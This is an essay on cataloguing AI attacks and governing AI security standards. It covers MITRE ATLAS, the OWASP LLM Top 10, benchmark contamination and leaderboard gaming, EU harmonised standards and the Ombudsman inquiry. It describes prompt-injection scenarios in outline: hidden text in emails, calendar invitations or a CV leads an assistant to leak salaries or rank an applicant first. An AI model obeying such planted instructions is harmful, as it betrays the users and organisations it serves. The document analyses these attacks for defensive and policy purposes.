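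Suppose a researcher finds that an email assistant obeys instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. If only the hiding place is new, the finding belongs under indirect prompt injection as an example. A separate entry makes more sense if the assistant stores the instruction in its memory and acts on it weeks later, because a filter on incoming mail would no longer be enough. MITRE (2020) applies similar reasoning to ATT&CK, where an entry should be specific enough to connect what an attacker does with what a defender could do about it.

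Cunningham and Dotter say it has become easier to submit techniques, mitigations and case studies to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue for AI. But ATLAS had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020, according to the security company Trend Micro, which gave the figure when it announced its own submission on data poisoning. Trend Micro's researchers had found more than 8,000 exposed stores of packaged software, 70 per cent of which let outsiders change the contents. The submission brought the company publicity and gave ATLAS a kind of case that few people outside a security company could have documented.

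OWASP collected new proposals for its 2025 list from 15 May to 15 June 2024, according to its *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024). Contributors filled in a template, and core team members led individual entries. One volunteer led three of the nine existing entries and one of the four new candidates, which gave one person a lot of control over the wording. A host that relies on volunteers could at least give each entry a second editor from another employer.

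### How much evidence an attack needs

The maturity labels in ATLAS are in effect three evidence thresholds. MITRE defines a technique as feasible if it has worked in a research setting, demonstrated if it has worked in a test on a realistic AI system, and realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Including feasible techniques makes ATLAS broader than its description in a MITRE fact sheet (2023), which mentions only real attacks and realistic demonstrations.

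ATT&CK is stricter. MITRE won't add techniques that are hypothetical, have worked only in a laboratory, or have been used only by red teams (testers who attack a system with its owner's permission). The rule was looser in 2020, when MITRE also drew on research into techniques that attackers were likely to adopt. In the email case, indirect prompt injection has only the "demonstrated" label in ATLAS, so on that evidence it wouldn't qualify for ATT&CK. Exfiltration through an agent's tools could qualify, because attackers have used it.

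| Evidence | ATT&CK | ATLAS | OWASP 2026 list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It works in a laboratory | Not enough | Feasible | Practitioners may vote for it |
| Testers have shown it on a realistic system | Not enough | Demonstrated | Practitioners may vote for it |
| Attackers have used it | Eligible | Realized | Counts in the incident data if a public database records it |
| It causes harm without an attacker | Out of scope | Out of scope | Can count, for example as misinformation |

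A high threshold for inclusion keeps defenders from spending money on attacks that nobody uses, but it also means that an attack enters the catalogue only after it has had victims. Labelling techniques by maturity, as ATLAS does, suits AI better because products change quickly and a laboratory attack may soon become practical. Cautious readers can filter out the less mature techniques.

The labels need upkeep, though. A "demonstrated" technique that criminals start using keeps its old label until somebody reports the case. The lowest threshold could also let in too many entries, because researchers can produce many variations on an attack that works in a laboratory. A host could remove a "feasible" technique after two years unless someone has shown it on a realistic system.

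### OWASP's first use of incident data

OWASP built its earlier lists on judgement, using brainstorming sessions, votes and practitioner feedback for the 2025 edition. In 2026 it checked the vote against records of what had gone wrong. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. The project then built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and found that 6,639 of the records had enough detail to sort.

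The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project's leaders feared that giving the data more weight could let one unusual year of incidents override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry when the data differed sharply from the vote. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), for example, misinformation came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and rose from ninth place to seventh.

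The ranking depends on which quantities OWASP weighted, as well as on the weights themselves. Suppose OWASP had taken a weighted average of each risk's rank in the vote and its rank in the incident data, using the same weights. Prompt injection came first in the vote but no higher than eleventh in the incident data, so its average would be at least (0.75 × 1) + (0.25 × 11) = 3.5. Invicti says the vote and the data fully agreed on only one entry, sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. If that means it ranked second in both, its average would be 2, and prompt injection would have lost first place.

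OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, or adjusted the result afterwards. Shares of the total would work, since a risk with 30 per cent of the votes and 1 per cent of the incidents would score 22.75, while one with 12 per cent of the votes and 20 per cent of the incidents would score 14. A host that combines votes and incidents should publish both sets of figures and the formula, so that readers can see how much the order depends on the weights.

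### What incident data miss

The 6,639 items combine software flaws from a vulnerability database with events from a harm database. Researchers found many of the flaws before anyone exploited them, and some of the events had no attacker. The total gives a useful picture of what has gone wrong with AI systems, but it is not a count of successful attacks or a rate of attack.

Both sources also leave a lot out. MITRE wrote in 2020 that victims never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover. Vulnerability databases work best for products that many customers use, so a flaw in one company's in-house email assistant will probably never get an ID number. OWASP had to drop 1,075 records, or 14 per cent, for lack of detail. If companies describe embarrassing attacks more vaguely than ordinary bugs, those attacks would have been dropped more often.

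In a simple count of incidents, a false answer that wasted ten minutes could add as much to the misinformation total as the leak of a whole payroll adds to the total for sensitive information disclosure. Since OWASP presents the list as a guide to the most critical risks, it would help to weight incidents by the harm they did, although many public records don't include enough information for that.

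The low count for prompt injection may reflect strong defences, as OWASP argues, or practitioners' exaggerated fear of it, but misclassification could also explain it. If a hidden line in an email makes the assistant leak salary figures, the victim sees the leak long before anyone finds the line. A classifier that gave the incident only one label could easily choose sensitive information disclosure and miss the injection that caused it.

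Better data could help distinguish between these explanations. If defences keep the count low, companies should be blocking many attempts, and those with weak defences should suffer more successful attacks. If practitioners overrate the risk, companies should be blocking few attempts, and even those with weak defences should suffer few successful attacks. To check for misclassification, reviewers could read a few hundred of the disclosure records and check whether an injection caused each leak.

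### What votes distort

Practitioners' votes reflect their worries, which depend on their jobs. Security staff look for attackers, so they may underrate the risk of a system being confidently wrong when no one has attacked it. Last year's list also influences this year's voters, because it determines which risks they discuss and train for.

Voters who sell security products have another reason to favour some categories. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list, a co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, said that expert judgement and incident data agreed most clearly on excessive agency, and that this showed companies where to start. Invicti says much the same about excessive agency in one passage, but elsewhere it says the two fully agreed only on sensitive information disclosure. The Zenity co-founder may be right, but a company choosing where to spend money should get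 that advice from someone who doesn't sell security products.

OWASP could test whether security vendors influence the ranking by recounting the vote without their employees. If excessive agency ranked third with those votes and sixth without them, the list should show both positions. The difference wouldn't prove the vendors wrong, since they may see more attacks than anyone else.

A ranking can also mislead readers even if every vote is sincere. Improper output handling, which covers applications that use a model's output without checking it, fell from fifth place to tenth in 2026. OWASP widened the category that year, and one contributor told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent. A buyer who drops tests for it because of its lower rank would be making a mistake.

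### Testing a definition with two coders

A definition works if different people apply it the same way. To test this, a host can have two coders independently label the same written cases. The percentage of cases on which they agree overstates their consistency, because two people who guessed would still sometimes match.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

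Suppose two coders each read 100 reports about email assistants and decide whether each describes an attack or an accident.

| | Coder B: attack | Coder B: accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coder A: attack | 40 | 10 |
| Coder A: accident | 10 | 40 |

Two coders label the same 100 cases as attacks or accidents and agree on 80. Each calls half the cases attacks, so by chance they would both say "attack" 25 per cent of the time and both say "accident" 25 per cent of the time, for a total chance agreement of 50 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, meaning the coders achieved 60 per cent of the possible improvement over chance.

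On a widely used scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, kappa values of 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, though they admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. With 100 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.76, so the host can't tell whether the true agreement is moderate or substantial. Using 400 cases would narrow the interval to about 0.52 to 0.68.

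Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If each coder called 90 of the 100 reports attacks, chance agreement would be 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The same 80 per cent agreement would then give a kappa of −0.11, slightly worse than chance. A test of a rare category therefore needs many cases that might belong in it, rather than a random sample in which nearly all cases belong elsewhere.

The 20 disagreements are more useful to an editor than the kappa. If most of them involve messages sent to the wrong person after an ambiguous request, the definition needs a sentence on whether an attack requires an adversary. The host should then test the new wording on new cases with new coders, because the first two coders have already learned what the editor wants.

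Figures on how consistently people apply AI attack taxonomies are hard to find. Neither MITRE's notes on the maturity labels nor OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list includes one. The closest published example, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), classifies failures rather than attacks. It sorts failures in groups of cooperating AI agents into 14 types and reports a kappa of 0.88 between human coders. That is very good agreement, but the coders had refined the definitions together over several rounds. A hospital security officer using the definitions for the first time would probably apply them less consistently.

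Wunder and colleagues (2023) studied how security professionals use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the scale on which Microsoft gave EchoLeak a 9.3. When 59 of the participants later rated the same flaws again, 68 per cent gave different severity ratings from their earlier ones. If professionals often change their own ratings on an established scale, a new AI classification standard shouldn't base legal duties on one person's score.

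Coders may also disagree for good reasons. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm, and he held repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling to bring his experts closer to agreement. Another thought a benchmark should record the range of views, since a stereotype in one country may mean little in another.

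When a question is factual, such as whether an assistant sent an email to an outside address, the host should keep working on the definition until coders agree. Forcing agreement on whether a reply was cruel would hide the fact that the answer depends partly on the reader. Quietly dropping every case on which coders disagree is the worst option, because the test would then contain only easy cases.

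### Mapping, versions and retired entries

Once people can apply an entry's definition, other documents will start to cite it, so its name and number need to stay stable. OWASP numbers its entries by rank. In 2025, LLM07 was system prompt leakage, the exposure of a developer's standing instructions to a model. In 2026, OWASP widened that entry to cover other hidden material, renamed it hidden context exposure and moved it to LLM08. LLM07 is now misinformation. A contract that requires tests for "LLM07" without giving the year could refer to either of two unrelated risks.

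MITRE avoids the problem by giving each technique a permanent number. When it renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in September 2025, the entry kept the number AML.T0053. OWASP could do the same for its risks and list their ranks separately.

OWASP has improved its mappings to other frameworks. In 2025, each entry had its own links. The 2026 edition has a single appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks and gives the version of each, according to Invicti. The appendix will still go out of date, but readers can use the listed versions to tell when it has.

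Every ATT&CK entry has a two-part version number. MITRE raises the first part when it changes the entry's name or scope, and the second when it adds examples, references or advice. A company that has built tests around version 1.3 can usually keep them for 1.4, but should reread the definition at 2.0. A taxonomy host could also require a new test with two coders whenever the first number changes.

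MITRE retires ATT&CK entries in three ways, according to its notes for October 2026. It revokes an entry that another entry replaces, deprecates one that has no replacement, or deletes the entry from the data. Deprecated entries disappear from the main website but remain in the data, so an analyst can still interpret a report that cites them.

That caution proved useful in the same release, when MITRE brought back a technique for delivering malicious mobile apps that had last appeared in version 11, from 2022. If MITRE had deleted the entry, its editors would have had to recreate it, and older reports might have cited an entry that no longer existed. Deletion makes sense only for mistakes such as duplicates, and even then the host should keep a record of the entry's number.

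### Public scenarios and held-out scenarios

Attack definitions can stay public indefinitely, but public test scenarios eventually become unreliable because they end up in training data, whether or not a developer intends it. Publishing scenarios still lets researchers find mistakes and repeat results, and it gives small developers something to practise on.

In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school arithmetic problems to match a well-known public set. Some models scored as much as 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, a sign that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets, so a public test is more misleading about some systems than others.

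AILuminate, the MLCommons chatbot test, has both a practice set and a hidden set of prompts. MLCommons publishes a free sample of 1,200 practice prompts. A host with two such sets can compare a system's scores on them. If an assistant passes 96 per cent of 1,000 practice scenarios but only 88 per cent of 1,000 hidden ones, the gap is far larger than chance would usually produce. The hidden scenarios might be harder, so the host should check whether other assistants show the same gap before accusing anyone of training on the practice set.

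Hidden prompts don't stay hidden for long unless the host controls how it runs the test. Most leading models run on their developers' servers, so a tester has to send the developer every prompt. To deal with this, the ARC Prize, a contest based on visual puzzles, keeps a "semi-private" set for commercial models it can reach only over the internet and a fully private set for programs it can run offline.

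When hosts can't get a copy of a leading model, they can require the developer to delete the test traffic. They can also mix real test prompts with decoys and replace some of the prompts after every round. Public files can carry a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers easily filter the file out of training data. This relies on developers' honesty, but if a model can reproduce the string, it may have been trained on the file, and the developer should explain why.

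Only the people who write and run the tests and a few inspectors from outside the host and the industry should see the hidden scenarios. Developers should get their results by category, along with a few retired examples, and be able to ask an inspector to review a result they think is wrong. Funders don't need to see the hidden scenarios.

### FrontierMath and the funder's copy

The FrontierMath benchmark shows what can go wrong when a funder does have access. Epoch AI, a research group, released this set of original, very difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after this announcement.

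In January 2025 Epoch said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 problems that Epoch was preparing. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. Epoch admitted it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom hadn't known who was paying or who would see their work.

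Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The model, the selection of problems and the computing time all differed from OpenAI's test, so the lower score doesn't prove cheating. But outsiders couldn't rule out cheating, and an honest developer lost some of the credit for a real advance.

A host can prevent this with a written contract, signed before the work starts, that denies the funder access to the hidden scenarios and their answers. The host should also tell every contributor who is paying. If the funder insists on a copy, the host can still use those scenarios for practice but should write a separate set for official results.

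### Private attempts and the Leaderboard Illusion

A developer can also raise its score without seeing a test in advance, by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few developers could do this on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4.

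The advantage comes partly from luck. Suppose a developer makes 27 versions of an email assistant, each of which would resist 90 per cent of attacks in the long run. The host tests each version on a fresh random sample of 200 held-out scenarios. The scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points, and the best of 27 scores tends to be about two standard deviations above the average. The developer could therefore expect to publish a score of about 94 per cent for an assistant no better than the rest.

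Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30 per cent. Developers can train on this data to learn what the Arena's users like. Several of the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they worked for Cohere, whose models the Arena also ranks. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study and said their policy on private testing was public and open to every developer.

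Private testing mainly helps developers with the money to train many versions, even if every developer is allowed to do it. A scenario library should therefore give each developer the same small number of official attempts per year and publish every result, including those for versions the developer never releases. Developers can experiment freely on the practice set.

### What driving tests can teach

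Makers of automated vehicles have shared test scenarios for longer than makers of AI assistants have. Germany's PEGASUS project, which ran from 2016 to 2019, developed a database of traffic situations for testing automated driving on motorways. In Britain, the University of Warwick helped create the Safety Pool database, to which different organisations can contribute. The EU-funded SUNRISE project instead designed a way for testers to search several databases through one system, so that owners could keep their own collections.

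German researchers popularised a way of describing driving scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as a car cutting in front of the test vehicle. A logical scenario gives ranges for the speeds and distances, and a concrete scenario fixes an exact value for each. The same levels would help a library of AI attacks and test scenarios decide what to publish.

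| Level | The email test | Access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | A stranger's email hides an instruction to send out confidential data | Public |
| Logical | The instruction is in the body, signature or attachment, in one of 20 languages, among 1 to 50 other emails, and the user wants either a summary or a reply | Public |
| Concrete | The instruction is in a signature, in Portuguese, among 12 other emails, and the user wants a summary | Held out |

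The logical scenario allows 3 × 20 × 50 × 2 = 6,000 combinations. Outsiders can criticise the ranges without learning which combinations the host will use. They could point out, for example, that the ranges omit calendar invitations. A developer that trains its assistant to handle all 6,000 combinations has at least fixed much of the problem.

The comparison with driving is limited because attackers, unlike weather and most drivers, change their behaviour in response to a defence. Engineers can record ordinary traffic to find out how often cars cut in and at what distance, but once assistants resist hidden text in signatures, attackers will try somewhere else. A library of attacks therefore needs new functional scenarios much more often than a library of motorway manoeuvres does.

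### Keeping scenarios current and retiring them

Benchmark developers know that their tests go out of date, but only one of the five whom Li and colleagues interviewed regularly updated his benchmark. The other four hadn't changed theirs since publication and had no plans to. They blamed the cost and the lack of reward, and one had given up on planned improvements because he couldn't tell whether anyone was using the benchmark.

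The developer who did update his work believed that a prompt is a valid test only until someone shares it, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset. Those who worked in industry said that their companies didn't rely on published benchmarks for important decisions. The companies instead used red teams, user logs and user feedback, and kept adjusting those methods.

Five interviews are too few to describe a field, especially as Li and colleagues found the participants through professional contacts and social media. The participants also worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, not on attacks. But their explanation is believable, because researchers get credit for publishing a new benchmark and very little for repairing an old one. Whoever runs a library of scenarios will have to pay someone to maintain them if they are to last.

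Li and colleagues found no established rules on when to revise or retire a benchmark, and they want academics and companies to agree on some. As signs that a benchmark needs revising or retiring, they propose saturation (nearly all systems score too well for the test to distinguish them), a change in the meaning of what the test measures, and a growing difference between the test and real use. They also suggest that a body such as NIST could collect information on who uses each benchmark and how.

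A scenario library could turn these into fixed rules. Each scenario would have a named maintainer and a review date within a year. The host would retire a held-out scenario at once if it leaked, and would review any scenario that every tested system had passed for two rounds. An update can bring an old weakness back, so instead of retiring a scenario that every system passes, the host could move it to a basic set that systems still have to pass but that no longer affects the ranking.

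Hosts should normally publish held-out scenarios after retiring them, along with the scores they produced. Outsiders could then check whether the secret tests had been fair, and developers could use them for practice. A host that knows its scenarios will become public in two years also has a good reason to write them carefully.

### Publishing dangerous details

Some scenarios shouldn't become public even after they are retired, because they would help an attacker more than a tester. A catalogue can usually include an attack's name, its definition, the strength of the evidence and the defences against it without printing text that works against a current product. People who find software flaws commonly wait before publishing them, often about 90 days, to give the maker time to fix them. The same practice works for most attacks on AI systems.

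Any delay in publishing an attack's details needs a time limit and an independent decision-maker. Otherwise, the maker of a weak product could cite safety to keep an embarrassing entry out of the catalogue. The catalogue's host could publish the attack's category immediately and have someone with no stake in the product decide when to release the details. For tests that involve weapons or critical infrastructure, the host may have to keep the details secret permanently and let inspectors with security clearance check them.

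MITRE's incident-sharing scheme has a similar division. MITRE says anyone can submit an incident, but only trusted contributors receive the anonymised data. Companies are more willing to report under those terms, but other readers can't check a catalogue entry based on a confidential report. The host should therefore mark such entries, state how many confidential cases support each one, and have an outside inspector confirm that the cases exist.

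## Giving a standard legal force and reviewing the body that wrote it

The EU reviews an entire standard before companies can rely on it to comply with the AI Act, whereas an inspector who confirms that a catalogue's confidential cases exist checks only a few entries. Governments, the European Parliament and the courts can review the standard again later. These reviews have already stopped one unsuitable standard, but reviewers are much less likely to notice an attack that the drafters left out.

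### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The process begins with a formal request from the European Commission. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and replaced it in 2025 with one that matches the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The new request requires the two bodies to report every six months on their progress and on how they have involved small firms and civil society.

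European Commission officials then follow the drafting. In February 2026, seven were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They explain the law to the drafters but don't vote or write text. A year earlier, a dozen officials had reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together.

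After the Enquiry and any Formal Vote, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, which has no special legal status yet. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the standard's substance and, if satisfied, has it cited in the EU's Official Journal. For AI standards, the Commission uses its own staff and a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The checklist covers, for example, whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether another tester could reproduce the tests.

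The presumption of conformity starts when the standard is cited. From then on, if an authority thinks a company following the standard has broken the law, it must show why. A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but this is usually more work. For some biometric systems, it also means paying an outside assessor when the company could otherwise have assessed itself.

| Stage | EN 18286, quality management | prEN 18282, cybersecurity |
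| --- | --- | --- |
| First request | May 2023 | May 2023 |
| Start of Enquiry | October 2025 | May 2026 |
| Adoption or publication | Adopted July 2026 | Publication planned for January 2027 |
| Citation | October 2026 | None yet |
| Start of the legal duty | December 2027 or August 2028 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The later start dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

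### Where a hidden instruction fits in Article 15

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary email assistant. But the Act treats AI that filters job applications as high-risk. Suppose the company lets its assistant sort emailed applications, and one applicant adds white text to a CV telling the assistant to rank it first.

Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against five categories of threat, from data poisoning to model flaws. According to the proposal for prEN 18282, which BSI published, the proposers worked from the Commission's draft request of May 2022 and the March 2024 text of the Act. They copied Article 15's list almost word for word into the proposed scope, and the list is still in the May 2026 draft.

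The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), adds a term that the Act lacks, indirect prompt injection, and its definition fits the CV exactly. However, according to the contents list, each of the Act's five categories has its own measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, while the threats specific to generative AI share a single clause of about a page.

The CV could also fit two of the older categories. It meets the draft's definition of model evasion because the applicant alters the system's correct behaviour on a particular input. It may also count as data poisoning, since the draft extends that term from training data to data that a system retrieves while running. The choice matters because a tester might examine the sources of the data under data poisoning, and the model's response to odd inputs under model evasion.

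The leaked salaries are harder to classify. The draft's examples of a confidentiality attack involve training data, a model's parameters and hidden system instructions, but not the contents of a user's mailbox. Its definition of a cybersecurity incident doesn't require an attacker, so it covers the salary figures sent to the wrong Sam more easily than the NIST taxonomy does. But the draft's measures are meant for attacks by malicious outsiders. A consumer association could have pointed out this mismatch during the Enquiry.

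CEN-CENELEC had scheduled the Enquiry for August 2025 but didn't start it until 7 May 2026. It plans to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. If the Commission then took about three months to cite it, the same time as between the adoption and citation of EN 18286, companies would have the cited standard in mid-April, less than eight months before the first high-risk rules apply.

The Commission will also have to decide how much freedom to allow providers. The draft lets a provider substitute other measures when a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", as long as it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This is sensible while defences are immature, but two providers with the same weakness could justify very different defences, even though the Commission's checklist is meant to prevent arbitrary choices.

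Some companies may not need prEN 18282. A high-risk system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. People who want to influence how European companies test for hidden instructions therefore have reason to follow the standards for that law too.

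### The first citation

EN 18286 sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its AI. It applies to providers in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it.

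Europe needed a separate text because ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fit Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. The Commission objected that the standard deals with risks to the organisation rather than to people. Adding a few clauses wouldn't have solved the problem, because the objection concerned the standard's foundations.

In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the newsletter writer adamleonsmith dates the AI Office's doubts about ISO/IEC 42001 to May 2024, five months after the standard was published. The replacement gained legal force 29 months later. The review kept an unsuitable standard from becoming a route to legal compliance, but producing a suitable one took more than two years.

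A company that follows EN 18286 is presumed to comply only with the requirements that the standard covers. A company with excellent quality procedures would still break Article 15 if its recruitment assistant had no adequate defence against hidden text. Buyers should therefore ask which articles a supplier's standards cover before accepting a general claim that its product follows the AI Act's harmonised standards.

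### Objections and common specifications

When a member state or the European Parliament formally objects to a cited standard, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Restricting it is often most useful, because the Commission could keep the presumption of conformity for most of a cybersecurity standard and remove it only for a weak clause on prompt injection. But the Commission would be judging an objection to a text it had approved itself.

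Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write common specifications, which create the same presumption as a cited standard. It can do this if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, provided that no suitable standard has been cited or is expected soon.

In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to use this power, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved deficient. Meanwhile, it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. Its reluctance is understandable, because the dozen officials who reviewed the drafts would struggle to replace the more than 200 experts registered with JTC 21. Still, a credible fallback gives the Commission some influence over a late or stubborn committee, and that influence weakens each time the Commission says it would rather wait.

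### What the courts have decided

The EU Court of Justice first had to decide whether it could interpret a harmonised standard. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The dispute depended partly on a European standard for such rock, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice what the standard meant.

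In October 2016 the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, so EU judges can interpret it. The Court based this partly on the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting closely and check the result. But it held that the presumption of conformity did not settle whether the rock was good enough under the sales contract. By the same reasoning, a hospital could still sue the supplier of a defective AI system that followed every cited standard.

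The second case, from March 2024, gave the public access to four standards, mostly on toy safety. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know had asked the Commission for them. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, but the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

The Commission accepts that it must disclose cited standards, which now include EN 18286. The ruling doesn't help someone who wants to read prEN 18282 while it can still be changed, because the right of free access begins only when the text is finished. In Germany, where comments closed on 15 July 2026, a copy of the draft costs at least €149.80, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

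### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to use these two judgments to open up the drafting of standards. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. On 16 July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the Commission must make sure their drafting is open and balanced.

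The campaigners wanted rules similar to those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on policy and new laws. They made four demands:

- The Commission should publish the affiliations of the experts who draft harmonised standards.
- Consultants should have to declare their interests and name the clients they represent.
- The public should be able to read committees' minutes and working documents.
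- The Commission should improve the balance of interests.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. The Commission had told the campaigners that it wasn't responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the two judgments.

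In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work and check the results, but maintained that drafting was a matter for private organisations. It listed improvements it had made since the James Elliott judgment, such as closer oversight of drafting and a handbook on standardisation, although the edition of the handbook it cited dates from 2015, the year before the judgment.

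On access, the Commission said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and didn't receive minutes directly. According to a footnote in the same reply, five officials in the AI Office unit, and a few elsewhere, can log in to JTC 21's folders. The Commission may be legally right that it doesn't "hold" a file on someone else's platform, but its officials can still consult records of how a future part of EU law came about, while the public can't. The Commission also fairly noted that the campaigners had never asked it to review its refusal.

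The Commission also argued that drafts and minutes aren't part of EU law, so the 2024 judgment creates no overriding public interest in disclosing them. It added that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The first argument is a reasonable reading of the judgment, but there might be other reasons to disclose them. In April, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the Court took no position on minutes or lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting about how the Commission could legally require more openness.

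The Commission's weakest reply was to the demand for expert-group rules. It objected that the conflict-of-interest rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, but it overlooked how those rules distinguish individuals from organisations. In the Commission's own groups, people appointed in a personal capacity must declare that they have no conflict of interest, while companies can join openly as organisations with their own interests if they are in the EU's Transparency Register. The Commission also publishes the groups' membership. It could have proposed the same distinction for JTC 21. The Commission also objected that disclosure might affect CEN-CENELEC's business model. That may apply to documents that the bodies sell, but it is hard to see how it applies to an expert's employer.

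On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the case with no finding of maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that its review of finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She also stressed the importance of transparency and suggested ways the Commission could encourage the bodies to be more open.

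The campaigners therefore got support for their argument about openness but none of their four demands. The Ombudsman's suggestions don't bind the Commission, and her mandate doesn't extend to private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. A finding that the Commission supervised them properly also doesn't establish that JTC 21 is balanced. The inquiry took 16 months from complaint to decision, and EN 18286 gained legal force six weeks before the inquiry ended.

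The regulation that postponed the high-risk rules also requires the Commission to request more standards, without undue delay, for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and other product laws. The current request already requires a report on who takes part. The Commission could use the next one to require CEN and CENELEC to publish the number of experts by employer and by paying client, along with minutes that don't name speakers, so that engineers remain free to disagree with their employers in meetings.

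### Adoption and review in the United States

In the US, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical. Each agency decides separately whether to put a standard in a regulation, so no single citation covers every company in the market. The agency normally has to publish its proposal and consider comments. It must name the edition it is adopting, so that a committee can't change the regulation by revising its standard.

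Procurement often makes a document binding sooner. Through a contract clause, the Defense Department required contractors to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, a list of security requirements for the sensitive government information they hold. The clause referred to the version in force when the department invited bids. In May 2024, as NIST prepared to publish a third revision, the department changed the clause to specify the second. Without that change, contractors would have faced new requirements as soon as NIST published the third.

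The government can also enforce such a clause after the fact. In October 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million, without admitting liability, to settle claims that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in 15 contracts with the Defense Department and NASA. This check is stronger than anything in a voluntary taxonomy, but it depends on the government being the customer, so it would not protect an employee whose salary leaked from a private company's mailbox without such a contract.

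American courts can overturn a regulation if the agency acted unlawfully or without good reason. They generally review the agency's decision and rarely have reason to examine the committee that wrote the standard, unless someone brings an antitrust case like the one over plastic pipe. Courts usually cannot review a purely voluntary document such as NIST's taxonomy.

Congress can change the rules for a whole area, as it did in a pipeline safety law signed in January 2012. The law barred the regulator from making new rules that incorporated private standards unless the public could read those standards for free. The European judges required something similar in 2024, though the US law covers only pipelines. Public.Resource.Org also won the US case on posting standards online, so both systems have moved toward wider public access to finished standards.

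The EU's system is better at preventing a bad standard from gaining general legal force, because one institution must approve it first. The American system lets an agency or buyer reject a standard without waiting for anyone else, and one agency's mistake doesn't bind the others. However, each agency may cite a different edition, which burdens small companies that sell to several of them.

### What a review can correct

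Reviewers of a finished standard mostly see its text, so they are best at finding faults that the text reveals.

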